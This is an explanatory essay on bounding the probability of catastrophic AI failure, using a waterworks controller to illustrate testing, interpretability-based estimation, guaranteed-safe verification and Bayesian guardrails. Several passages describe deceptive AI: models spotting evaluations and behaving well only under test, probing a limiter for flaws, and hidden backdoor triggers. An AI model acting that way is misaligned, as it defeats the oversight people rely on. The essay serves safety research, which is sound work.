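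Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in the mid-1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar signals and determines whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

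Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would have been expected if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistakes, even at different universities. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

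Versions can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million we would get by multiplying the two failure rates as if the failures were independent. One program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

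Experiments can expose this problem in moderately reliable programs but can't rule it out in very reliable ones. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so if the versions failed independently, joint failures would be billions of hours apart. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a tester who watches for 100 years still has about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure.

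The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again, now that language models have made it cheap to write many versions. Cost was the main objection for most of the method's history, but making programs cheaper does not make their faults more independent. Three versions written by one model may well share more faults than three written by people at different universities. Extra versions still tend to improve reliability, but engineers can't claim the improvement they would calculate by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

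### A channel that may be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. Sizewell B has two protection systems, and either can shut the reactor down. The main one, channel A, runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would believe that it has no faults. The backup, channel B, is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby asked how likely it is that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand, rather than how often it fails.

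Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The argument has three steps.

1. The reactor is in danger only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, this never happens.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. The chance of a joint failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
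3. Once pA is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make A more likely to fail on this particular demand. So the chance of both is pA × pB.

The problem of hard inputs does not arise, because imperfection is a property of B as a whole, and we learn nothing about which demand has just come up from knowing that B is imperfect.

The waterworks can use the same arrangement. Channel A is the AI controller, which chooses the dose. Channel B is the limiter, the line of code that caps the dose at the legal limit. Suppose 3,000 simulated days without a dangerous request have bounded the chance that the controller makes one at one in 1,000 per day. The engineers have a machine-checked proof that the limiter works, but they allow a 1% chance that the limiter is imperfect, because the specification might contain the wrong limit or the valve might malfunction. The chance of a disaster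 on a given day is then at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000.

The proof now serves as evidence for a probability. If the engineers would have put the chance of an imperfect limiter at 10% without the proof and put it at 1% with it, the proof has made the bound ten times lower without anyone claiming certainty. However, the 1% is a degree of belief. Littlewood and Rushby considered values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 believable, but conceded that nobody had experience of assessing such a probability. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes to base it on the operating record of similar systems. If the engineers started from ignorance and used the formula for past successes, they would need 98 perfect predecessors to reach 1%.

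This doubt does not accumulate over time, just as it does not with Yudkowsky's proof-checked rewrites. The chance that the limiter ever lets a disaster through is at most 1%, however many years it runs.

A fault common to both channels can still make the whole system fail. Littlewood and Rushby added a term C for this, which gives a bound of about C + pA × pB. They suggested one in 100,000 for C, so with the figures above the total is about one in 50,000. Improving the channels can't bring the total below C. If pA and pB both fell to one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but the total would still be slightly above one in 100,000. The council wants one in ten million per year, so C alone is 100 times too high.

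An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 had a fault of this kind. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers was generating the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a fuel computer was working properly, and that mistake disabled the backup along with the main system.

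The third step of the argument may also fail if channel A is a capable AI. Unlike a reactor's software, an AI that wanted to overdose the water might study the limiter, behave perfectly if it found no flaw, and request a lethal dose as soon as it found one. Learning that B is imperfect would then make a failure of A much more likely, and the bound would rise from pA × pB to pB alone. The limiter would still be worth having, but the 3,000 clean days would no longer lower the bound.

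### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three requires the trials to be drawn from the same distribution as future use. Ladkin gives two examples of how easily trials can fail to match that use. In the first, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. A customer whose equipment occasionally produces that combination will see failures that never appeared in years of records. In the second, developers were sure that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

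If a fraction δ of real inputs is of a kind that the tests never included, the system could fail on all of them, so the bound on its failure rate after n clean trials rises from about 3/n to about 3/n + δ. With three billion clean trials and δ at one in 10,000, the bound is about one in 10,000, and more tests of the same kind can't bring it below that. δ is hard to estimate or keep small because people constantly give a general-purpose AI new kinds of tasks, and an AI that acts in the world changes the situations it will meet next.

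Testers also have to notice every failure. This may be easy for a pump, but someone has to read an AI's answer to see whether it is dangerous. At one minute each, three billion answers would take a single reader about 5,700 years without a break. An automated checker is faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If it misses the failures that look most like good behaviour, the bound can't be corrected because nobody knows what share of failures it misses.

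Adversarial users cause a different problem, because they choose their inputs. Suppose that one request in a billion makes a model give dangerous instructions. An attacker who sends 1,000 random requests per second will find one in about 12 days on average, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far less time. The attacker can then reuse the request and publish it for others. After that, the failure rate in real use depends on how many people want the instructions, not on the original one-in-a-billion rate. If skilled attackers test a model and find no failures, that is better evidence, but only about attackers with similar skill and patience.

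The last difficulty is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that ordinary software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only then. In the example Yudkowsky gave Open Philanthropy's group, 10,000 good results came from an AI that lacked the power to do anything else. An AI that recognises tests could produce the same record while already having that power.

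In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model of that year, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. This means that, given one example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both the model and the humans did better on transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a concern because agents can do more damage.

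Recognising tests matters only if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose that it recognises a fraction r of tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests are informative, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − r)n). If r is 90%, the testers need ten times as many trials for the same bound, and if it is 99.9%, they need 1,000 times as many. The problem could be worse with a cautious model, which might misbehave only when it is almost sure that the situation is real. Such a model could pass every test, even if it thought that many of them were probably real use.

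Testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by replaying requests from real users. This works best when the AI only has to answer a question. If an agent sends emails or opens valves, the test also needs something that responds to those actions, and testers have to simulate any people or equipment they can't put at risk.

Testing the AI in real use avoids the problem of imitation, but it is slow and puts the people who rely on the system at risk. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the council would need about ten million disaster-free years before it could expect the chance of disaster in the next year to be below one in ten million. If 10,000 towns pooled their records, they would still need 1,000 years, and all of them would have to keep the same version of the AI throughout.

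## Can a rare failure's probability be estimated from a model's internals?

Testers who see only an AI's outputs need about three billion trials without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a billion. Developers can also read every weight in the network and every activation, the number a neuron produces for a given input. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, proposed using these numbers to estimate the chance of a catastrophe too rare to appear in a test. So far researchers can do this only for small networks or networks with random weights, and they get estimates rather than upper bounds.

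The example in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is an AI engineering assistant, M, which reads a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A second program, the catastrophe detector C, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. ARC wants to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from a stated distribution D.

D could describe the inputs that a red team produces when it tries to make the AI misbehave. A red team that has found no misbehavior may still have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it on each try.

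Suppose C raises the alarm only if an action scores too high on 20 measures at once. For each measure, researchers find a feature inside M that drives the score up and is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of an alarm is (1/100)^20, or 10^(−40). A few thousand inputs are enough to estimate how often each feature is active, but no feasible test would find an input on which all 20 are active.

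ARC doesn't need such figures to be accurate. One of its main worries is a deceptive AI, which behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such an AI might mistake a test for real use once in a trillion times. A harmless AI would cause a catastrophe only if it stumbled on a complicated plan for one, with a chance of perhaps 10^(−40). An estimate wrong by a factor of a billion would still distinguish the two.

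### Assuming that things are unrelated

Multiplying the 20 probabilities is a heuristic argument. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) explains the rule behind it, which is to treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then correct the estimate.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, about one number in 190 would begin a twin pair. But every prime above 2 is odd, so if x is prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other divisors partly cancel this effect. The known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%, to one in 145.

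The same rule again gives a one in 190 chance that x and x + 1 are both prime, and it implies that, with probability 1, there are infinitely many such pairs. But 2 and 3 are the only pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

An estimate for the waterworks controller could be wrong in the same way. Suppose the controller requests a lethal dose only when three internal features are all active, each on one input in 1,000. The engineers first estimate the probability of such a request at one in a billion. They then notice that two of the features depend on the same flow sensor and are almost always active together, so they raise the estimate to one in a million. The first estimate was 1,000 times too low, even though it was the best guess from what they knew.

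A proof would have ruled out every such link in advance. A heuristic argument covers only the links that someone has noticed, so its result is not an upper bound at any level of confidence. Christiano and colleagues conceded that adding valid arguments can by chance make an estimate less accurate, and that someone who looks for misleading ones will usually find them. A developer who wanted a low estimate could report only the arguments that reduce it. Christiano and colleagues also listed six conditions that a reasonable estimation procedure should meet, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no procedure that met them all.

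ARC gives an example of the rule failing badly inside a network. One layer computes some complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. If an alarm went off whenever 20 such checks all found agreement, the method would estimate its probability at about one in a million, even though it would go off every time.

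Heuristic arguments can deal with triggers that no search would find. Suppose an AI misbehaves only if SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, turns its input into all zeros. Nobody knows how to find such an input, but treating the bits as independent coin flips gives a chance of 2^(−256), or about 10^(−77), that a random input would trigger the misbehavior.

### Rare words from small language models

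Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several estimation methods on language models with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used a harmless event in which the model's first choice for the next token is one it almost never picks. They drew the inputs from eight formally defined distributions. To find the true probabilities, they ran the models on about four billion random inputs each and kept tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested each method with only 65,536 runs, too few to expect a typical target token to appear even once.

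One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token, samples them more often than they would normally occur, and corrects the estimate for the difference. Suppose a model picks the token only if three particular words all appear in the input, and each word independently has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing. The true probability is one in a billion. Once the search has found these words, researchers draw new inputs in which each word appears half the time, so one input in eight produces the token. This makes such inputs 500 × 500 × 500, or 125 million, times as common. Dividing 1/8 by 125 million recovers the true probability of one in a billion. If other words also trigger the token and the search misses them, the estimate will usually be too low.

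The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and uses it to estimate how often they would reach values that nobody has observed. One version splits the final activations for each input into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines each first part with every remainder, so 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

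Both approaches beat plain sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out a likely source of error in the recombination method. The method makes sure the two parts are uncorrelated, but it needs them to be independent. For example, if one part is always the square of the other, and positive and negative values are equally common, the two can be uncorrelated even though one determines the other. If the parts are dependent, many of the 4.3 billion combinations might never occur in the real model.

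These results favour searching for inputs over extrapolating from activations. But a search can't help with an input nobody can find, like the one that SHA-256 turns into zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore argued for new methods that would give stronger guarantees about the worst case. With a good enough method, developers could train a model to reduce its estimated probability of failure. This would generalise adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to handle them.

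### Networks with random weights

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the principle states that every network has an explanation of its structure that would let an estimator do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation need not make sense to people and may be as large as the network itself.

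ARC also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. The estimator must not assume that a network behaves the same way on unchecked inputs as on checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allow about a million combinations, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone tries 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would still assume that the untested combinations average 0, and so estimate about 100 in a million, until it had a structural reason to expect 1 from them too. This caution is meant for networks that training may have shaped to look good in tests.

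If we know how a neuron's inputs are distributed, we can calculate how often it fires from its weights alone. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 100 independent inputs by a weight of 0.1 and adds the results, and each input follows the standard bell curve. The variance of the sum is 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the sum also follows the standard bell curve. If the neuron fires only when the sum is above 5, it fires on about one input in 3.5 million.

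After several layers, the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, corrected for this with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances and continues with relations among three or more activations. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them at each layer. ("MLP" stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network.)

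They tested it on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation. For rare events, they gave it about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. Its typical error was under 30% even for probabilities of about one in 570,000. At that probability, sampling with the same budget would nearly always produce no such events, giving an estimate of zero.

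The 30% is an average over many random networks, so the error for a particular network could be much larger. The algorithm also did worse than sampling in some tests with eight hidden layers. Its biggest limitation is that it relies on random weights. Training can make particular high-order relations important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, which still needs an "inductive step" to cover each step of training.

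The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record a network's structure as training creates it, since that structure could be hidden in the finished network. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, says that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

A method that only matched random sampling would also be useless for a one-in-a-billion event, because sampling fails there too. ARC expects a method that can match sampling on every network to do far better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit. There is still little evidence for this. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several mathematical problems, but none involved learned parameters. ARC had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic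 factor. In December, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported this speed-up for some problems and a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle.

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the group has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He noted that nobody can yet analyse how GPT-5.6 works well enough to predict how often it will solve simple maths problems.

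### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that needs no explanation of the network and works on full-sized language models. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that query in a specified bad way. If the bad response is a fixed text, researchers can calculate this chance without seeing the model produce it, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's successive tokens. For example, a response of eight tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has a probability of 10^(−16).

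Hydrologists use extreme-value theory to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The same theory can predict how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the largest is 10^(−16) among 100 queries, 10^(−8) among 1,000 and 10^(−4) among 10,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10^(−2) for 100,000 queries and 10^(−1) for a million, at which point somebody is quite likely to get the bad response. In the experiments, this method could predict bad behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number of queries tested. A developer could also track the largest elicitation probability after release and stop the model if it rises too high.

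The method does not yet include a way to measure the forecast's uncertainty. It also assumes that the worst queries in a million are a more extreme version of the worst in 10,000. Suppose that one query in ten million contains a secret password that makes the model obey any request. The tested queries would probably not include the password, and their elicitation probabilities would give no sign that it exists.

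A model can also give different answers to the same query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety evaluations focus on which inputs produce harmful outputs and neglect this randomness. If a query gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record it as safe.

### Proofs that use an explanation

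*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves bounds, but for much simpler models. The researchers trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a short list. They then used mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its answers, to help prove a minimum accuracy for each network. A proof that accuracy is at least 99% also proves that the failure rate is at most 1%.

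The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. An explanation of how the network works allows a shorter proof. If the network picks the largest number by attending most to it, a proof can check how strongly attention favours larger numbers instead of checking every list.

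*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the program that does this, a verifier that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A poor explanation makes the bound loose but still true, whereas in a heuristic argument it can make the answer wrong.

The bounds get weaker because no explanation accounts for everything in a network. Suppose the correct answer leads by a margin of 1, and the explanation leaves out 50 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.05. A proof has to allow for all 50 reducing the margin, by a total of 2.5, which is more than the margin itself. If the effects are independent and equally likely to go either way, their total is typically about 0.35, and they reduce the margin by more than 1 only a few times in 1,000. The worst-case total grows in proportion to the number of effects, while the typical total grows with its square root, so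 the gap widens as networks get larger. The 2024 work identified these accumulating errors as a key obstacle and suggested heuristic guarantees as a possible solution. These would make larger models easier to analyse, but the result would no longer be a proved bound.

### Which inputs, and who defines a catastrophe?

Each method gives a probability for a particular distribution of inputs and a particular event.

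| Method | Result | Inputs | Event in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling and activation extrapolation | Estimate | Eight formally defined text distributions | The model picks a chosen token |
| Cumulants, for random networks | Estimate, with proved average accuracy for wide enough networks | Random numbers from a bell curve | An output value is above 3 |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Estimate | Queries like those tested | Harmful answers or actions that the researchers specified |
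| Compact proofs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Random lists of numbers | The model picks the wrong number |

No formula describes what people will type into a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about those inputs from samples because nobody has optimised them to fool testers, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so. But inputs change over time. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Suppose one in a billion of today's inputs would trigger the bad behaviour. In 2032 nearly all inputs will, even though the model is the same. If developers could estimate the small probability today, they could train the model until that probability disappeared.

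That only works if the trigger has some chance of appearing in today's input distribution. A deceptive AI might misbehave only after an event its developers do not foresee, such as the solution of a particular cryptographic puzzle. ARC hopes eventually to include any information the AI has about future inputs in the estimate, but it has no method for doing so.

The events in the table were easy to define because the researchers could choose them, just as the council could choose a chlorine level for the waterworks. For a general-purpose AI, whoever builds the detector C has to decide what counts as a catastrophe, and Alignment Research Center researchers don't yet know how to build a good detector. Their default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine each action the stronger AI suggests, with plenty of time and the chance to question the stronger AI.

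The estimate leaves out any harmful plan that the stronger AI can devise but the weaker one could never recognise. False alarms, in contrast, make the estimate too high. Suppose the detector wrongly objects to one harmless action in a million. The estimate is then about one in a million both for a harmless AI and for a deceptive AI that acts harmfully once in a trillion times, so developers can no longer tell them apart. A compact proof about M and C together would limit only how often C raises the alarm, so it would have both problems.

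## Can one prove a bound on the probability of harm?

A computer can prove an upper bound on the probability of a harmful event inside a mathematical model, and for a small model this takes a fraction of a second. Applying the bound to a real system, such as a waterworks, means assuming that the model is right or errs on the safe side, which no proof can establish. David Dalrymple, joint lead author on the best-known proposal for AI with such guarantees, has conceded that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that a catastrophe won't be "caused by an unfortunate coincidence". He wants to prove limits on the probability of one instead.

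### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The specification should express a level of risk that society has chosen, ideally after public deliberation. The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overstate the danger where it can't be exact.

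The definition allows any kind of AI, even a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its outputs pass the verifier before they take effect. Researchers who estimate risk from a network's internals have to explain the network, but with this approach they have to explain its environment, which may be simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are much shorter than a description of how to play chess well.

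World models range from Level 0, which means having no model, to Level 5. At Level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At Level 3, human experts have audited the whole model, and at Level 4, somebody has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The waterworks limiter can meet such a specification, since the dose it requests never exceeds the legal limit, whatever happens in town. But such a specification can cover only the system's inputs and outputs. A specification about people's health needs a model of how the water reaches them and what it does to them.

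The verifier's levels describe how much the council would learn from it.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Results of tests, from improvised ones to standard ones to randomly generated ones |
| 4 and 5 | An automated search for situations in which the controller fails, which at Level 5 also uses its internal states |
| 6 and 7 | A search that would cover every situation if it ran forever |
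| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | A number that the probability of failure in the model cannot exceed, or a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need at least Level 8, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows an estimate of an upper bound that becomes correct only as the computing time grows without limit. If the council stops such a computation after a day, the estimate may still be too low.

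### A waterworks with three states

A Markov model is a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, where each move depends only on the current state. Suppose that the controller's behaviour, together with the sensors and the maintenance crew, gives the waterworks these daily probabilities:

- From *normal*, the main sensor starts to drift with probability 0.001. Otherwise the state stays normal.
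- From *drifting*, the crew repairs the sensor with probability 0.9, and the controller causes an overdose with probability 0.0001. Otherwise the sensor keeps drifting.
- *Overdose* is the catastrophe, and the calculation stops there.

Let N(k) be the probability of an overdose within k days when the sensor starts out normal, and D(k) the same probability when it starts out drifting. Both are zero for k = 0, and after that

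N(k) = 0.999 × N(k−1) + 0.001 × D(k−1)

D(k) = 0.0001 + 0.9 × N(k−1) + 0.0999 × D(k−1).

On the first day nothing can go wrong from the normal state, so N(1) = 0. N(2) is 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10^(−7), or one in ten million, which already equals ε, the council's limit for the whole year. After 365 days the probability is about 4 × 10^(−5), or one in 25,000. This exceeds ε, so the verifier rejects the controller.

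Now suppose the engineers add a limiter that independently stops all but one in 1,000 of these overdoses. The daily chance of an overdose while the sensor drifts falls to 10^(−7), and the yearly risk falls to about 4 × 10^(−8), or one in 25 million, so the controller passes.

The verifier can also check a shorter argument, called a certificate, which gives every state a danger score. Suppose normal scores 0, drifting scores 1.2 × 10^(−7) and overdose scores 1. The average score one day after drifting is about 1.1 × 10^(−7), so it does not rise. The average score one day after normal is 0.001 × 1.2 × 10^(−7), a rise of 1.2 × 10^(−10). Over 365 days the average score therefore cannot exceed 365 × 1.2 × 10^(−10), which is about 4.4 × 10^(−8). Since an overdose scores 1 and nothing scores below 0, the probability of an overdose cannot exceed the average score. This bound is slightly looser than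 the exact answer, but it is still below ε, and proving it takes two inequalities instead of 365 rounds of calculation.

Certificates matter because realistic models have too many states to check one by one. Twenty sensors with ten possible readings each have 10^20 combinations. An AI can search for a suitable scoring function, which may be a neural network, and the verifier only has to check that the inequalities hold everywhere. This check is still hard for systems much larger than the six-dimensional ones in the 2026 verification competition.

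The figures in the model do not have to be exact. With the limiter in place, the yearly risk stays below ε as long as the sensor starts to drift on no more than about one day in 400, so the engineers need only a safe upper limit on that rate.

Human behaviour is harder to put a number on, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing a whole set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. If the set includes a crew that never comes, the sensor keeps drifting once it starts, the yearly risk rises to about one in 170,000, and the controller again fails to meet the specification. The engineers could exclude that possibility from the model, but then the guarantee would no longer cover a strike. They could also have the controller stop dosing whenever the crew misses a visit, which would make the proof easier but would also make the waterworks less useful.

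A bound can be true but too loose to justify using the AI, in which case the verifier rejects a controller that may have been safe. A scheme like this should err in that direction, because the more dangerous failure is a tight bound derived from a false model, which could lead the verifier to accept an unsafe controller.

### A bound for when nobody knows which theory is true

Engineers often have several theories of how a system behaves and can't tell which is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a bound on the probability of harm that holds despite this uncertainty. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one, and a majority vote could overrule that member. Believing whichever member predicts the most harm is safe,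 but one member with an implausible theory could then block every action. The method therefore gives more weight to theories that fit the data better.

1. Give each theory τ a prior weight P(τ), before seeing any data.
2. After observing data D, calculate each theory's posterior weight, P(τ | D), which is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ). Theories that made the data likely gain weight.
3. For each action that the AI proposes, ask every theory how likely the action is to cause harm.
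4. Search for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and block the action if that theory puts the chance of harm above a set limit.

Their first theorem covers data drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The search picks the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. With probability 1, there is some number of observations after which the true probability of harm never exceeds the probability the chosen theory gives.

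The proof uses the fact that, with enough data, the true theory ends up with the largest posterior weight. The chosen theory has the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, so its product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since its weight is no larger than the true theory's, its probability of harm must be at least as large.

We can't tell from the theorem how many observations are enough. Suppose the controller proposes to reverse the flow in an old water main, and the engineers have three theories about the sediment inside it.

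| Theory | Chance of harm | Weight now | Weight after more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hardly any sediment | 0.1% | 90% | 92% |
| B: some sediment | 1% | 8% | 7.8% |
| C: a lot of toxic sediment | 30% | 2% | 0.2% |

At present C has the largest product, 0.006, so the bound is 30% and the guardrail will probably block the action. After more data, A has the largest product and the bound falls to 0.1%. If B is true, the bound is then ten times too low. The theorem allows this mistake because B has not yet overtaken A.

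The second theorem works from the first observation and does not require independent data, which is important because an AI's own actions affect what it observes next. It replaces the single chosen theory with a set. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory above it. Let δ be the chance of failure that the user will accept, and τ* the true theory. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

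P(harm | τ*) ≤ the largest P(harm | τ) among the theories in the set.

Misleading data can reduce the true theory's posterior weight, but is unlikely to reduce it very much. Bengio and colleagues explain this by comparing the reciprocal of that weight to a share price. The reciprocal starts at 1/P(τ*) and, when the true theory generates the data, does not rise on average. A share price that does not rise on average cannot have a better than one in ten chance of rising tenfold, because then someone could make money on average by buying the share and waiting. For the same reason, the reciprocal's chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ × P(τ*), which is more than α, and the true theory stays in the set.

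Raising α can tighten the bound, but it makes the bound less likely to hold. In the sediment example, suppose the true theory had a prior weight of at least 20%. With α at 1%, the set contains all three theories, and the bound of 30% holds with probability of almost 95%. With α at 5%, C drops out and the bound falls to 1%, but it holds with probability of only about 75%.

### What the Bayesian bound assumes

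Both theorems require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. If its prior weight is zero and the data are independent draws, the weight moves to the theories that come closest to predicting the data. For the waterworks, this could be a theory that describes ordinary days very well but is badly wrong about floods. The bound on harm would then no longer follow. Bengio and colleagues hope that future work with partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, could remove the need for one complete and correct theory.

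Even if the true theory is on the list, its weight may be tiny. Suppose that the prior halves for each extra bit needed to write a theory down, and that the true theory takes 100 bits, which is very short for a description of a town. Its prior weight is then about 10^(−30). The council wants a total risk of at most one in ten million, so δ can't be larger than that, and α has to be below about 10^(−37), which means the guardrail has to keep theories that are almost certainly false.

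More data can remove many of these rival theories. One that starts with the same weight as the truth, but gives each observation half as much probability as the truth does, drops out after about 125 observations. But some rivals never drop out. For example, a theory could match the true one except that it predicts reversing the flow next Tuesday will poison the town. It fits every observation made before Tuesday as well as the true theory does. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to write down, the theory keeps about a millionth of the true theory's weight, far above 10^(−37). There is a similar theory for every other action, including doing nothing, so the guardrail could not approve any action.

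Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. That would help with actions the mentor has shown, but a theory can always predict disaster in the first situation that looks slightly different. The prior has to make such theories unlikely enough to ignore, so the bound depends on someone's judgment about which exceptions are far-fetched.

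They tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The player can see which of ten features each arm has, and a hidden list determines which features pay. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. An arm's payouts vary randomly around an average equal to the number of paying features it has. The machine explodes if a single payout is too high, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 pulls, and each result is an average over 10,000 games.

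For comparison, one guardrail had access to the hidden list. There were almost no explosions when it allowed only a small chance of an explosion per pull, but many when it allowed a 10% chance. We should expect this from a limit on each action, since 25 pulls with a 10% chance each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

The performance of the guardrail based on the second theorem depended heavily on α. Each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 1/20,000. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected nearly every arm, so the player was safe but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few arms and the machine often exploded, and it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. With values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the predictions of all the theories and isn't based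 on such a theorem. The guardrail based on the first theorem was about as cautious as the second-theorem guardrail with a very low α, although the game didn't meet the first theorem's assumptions.

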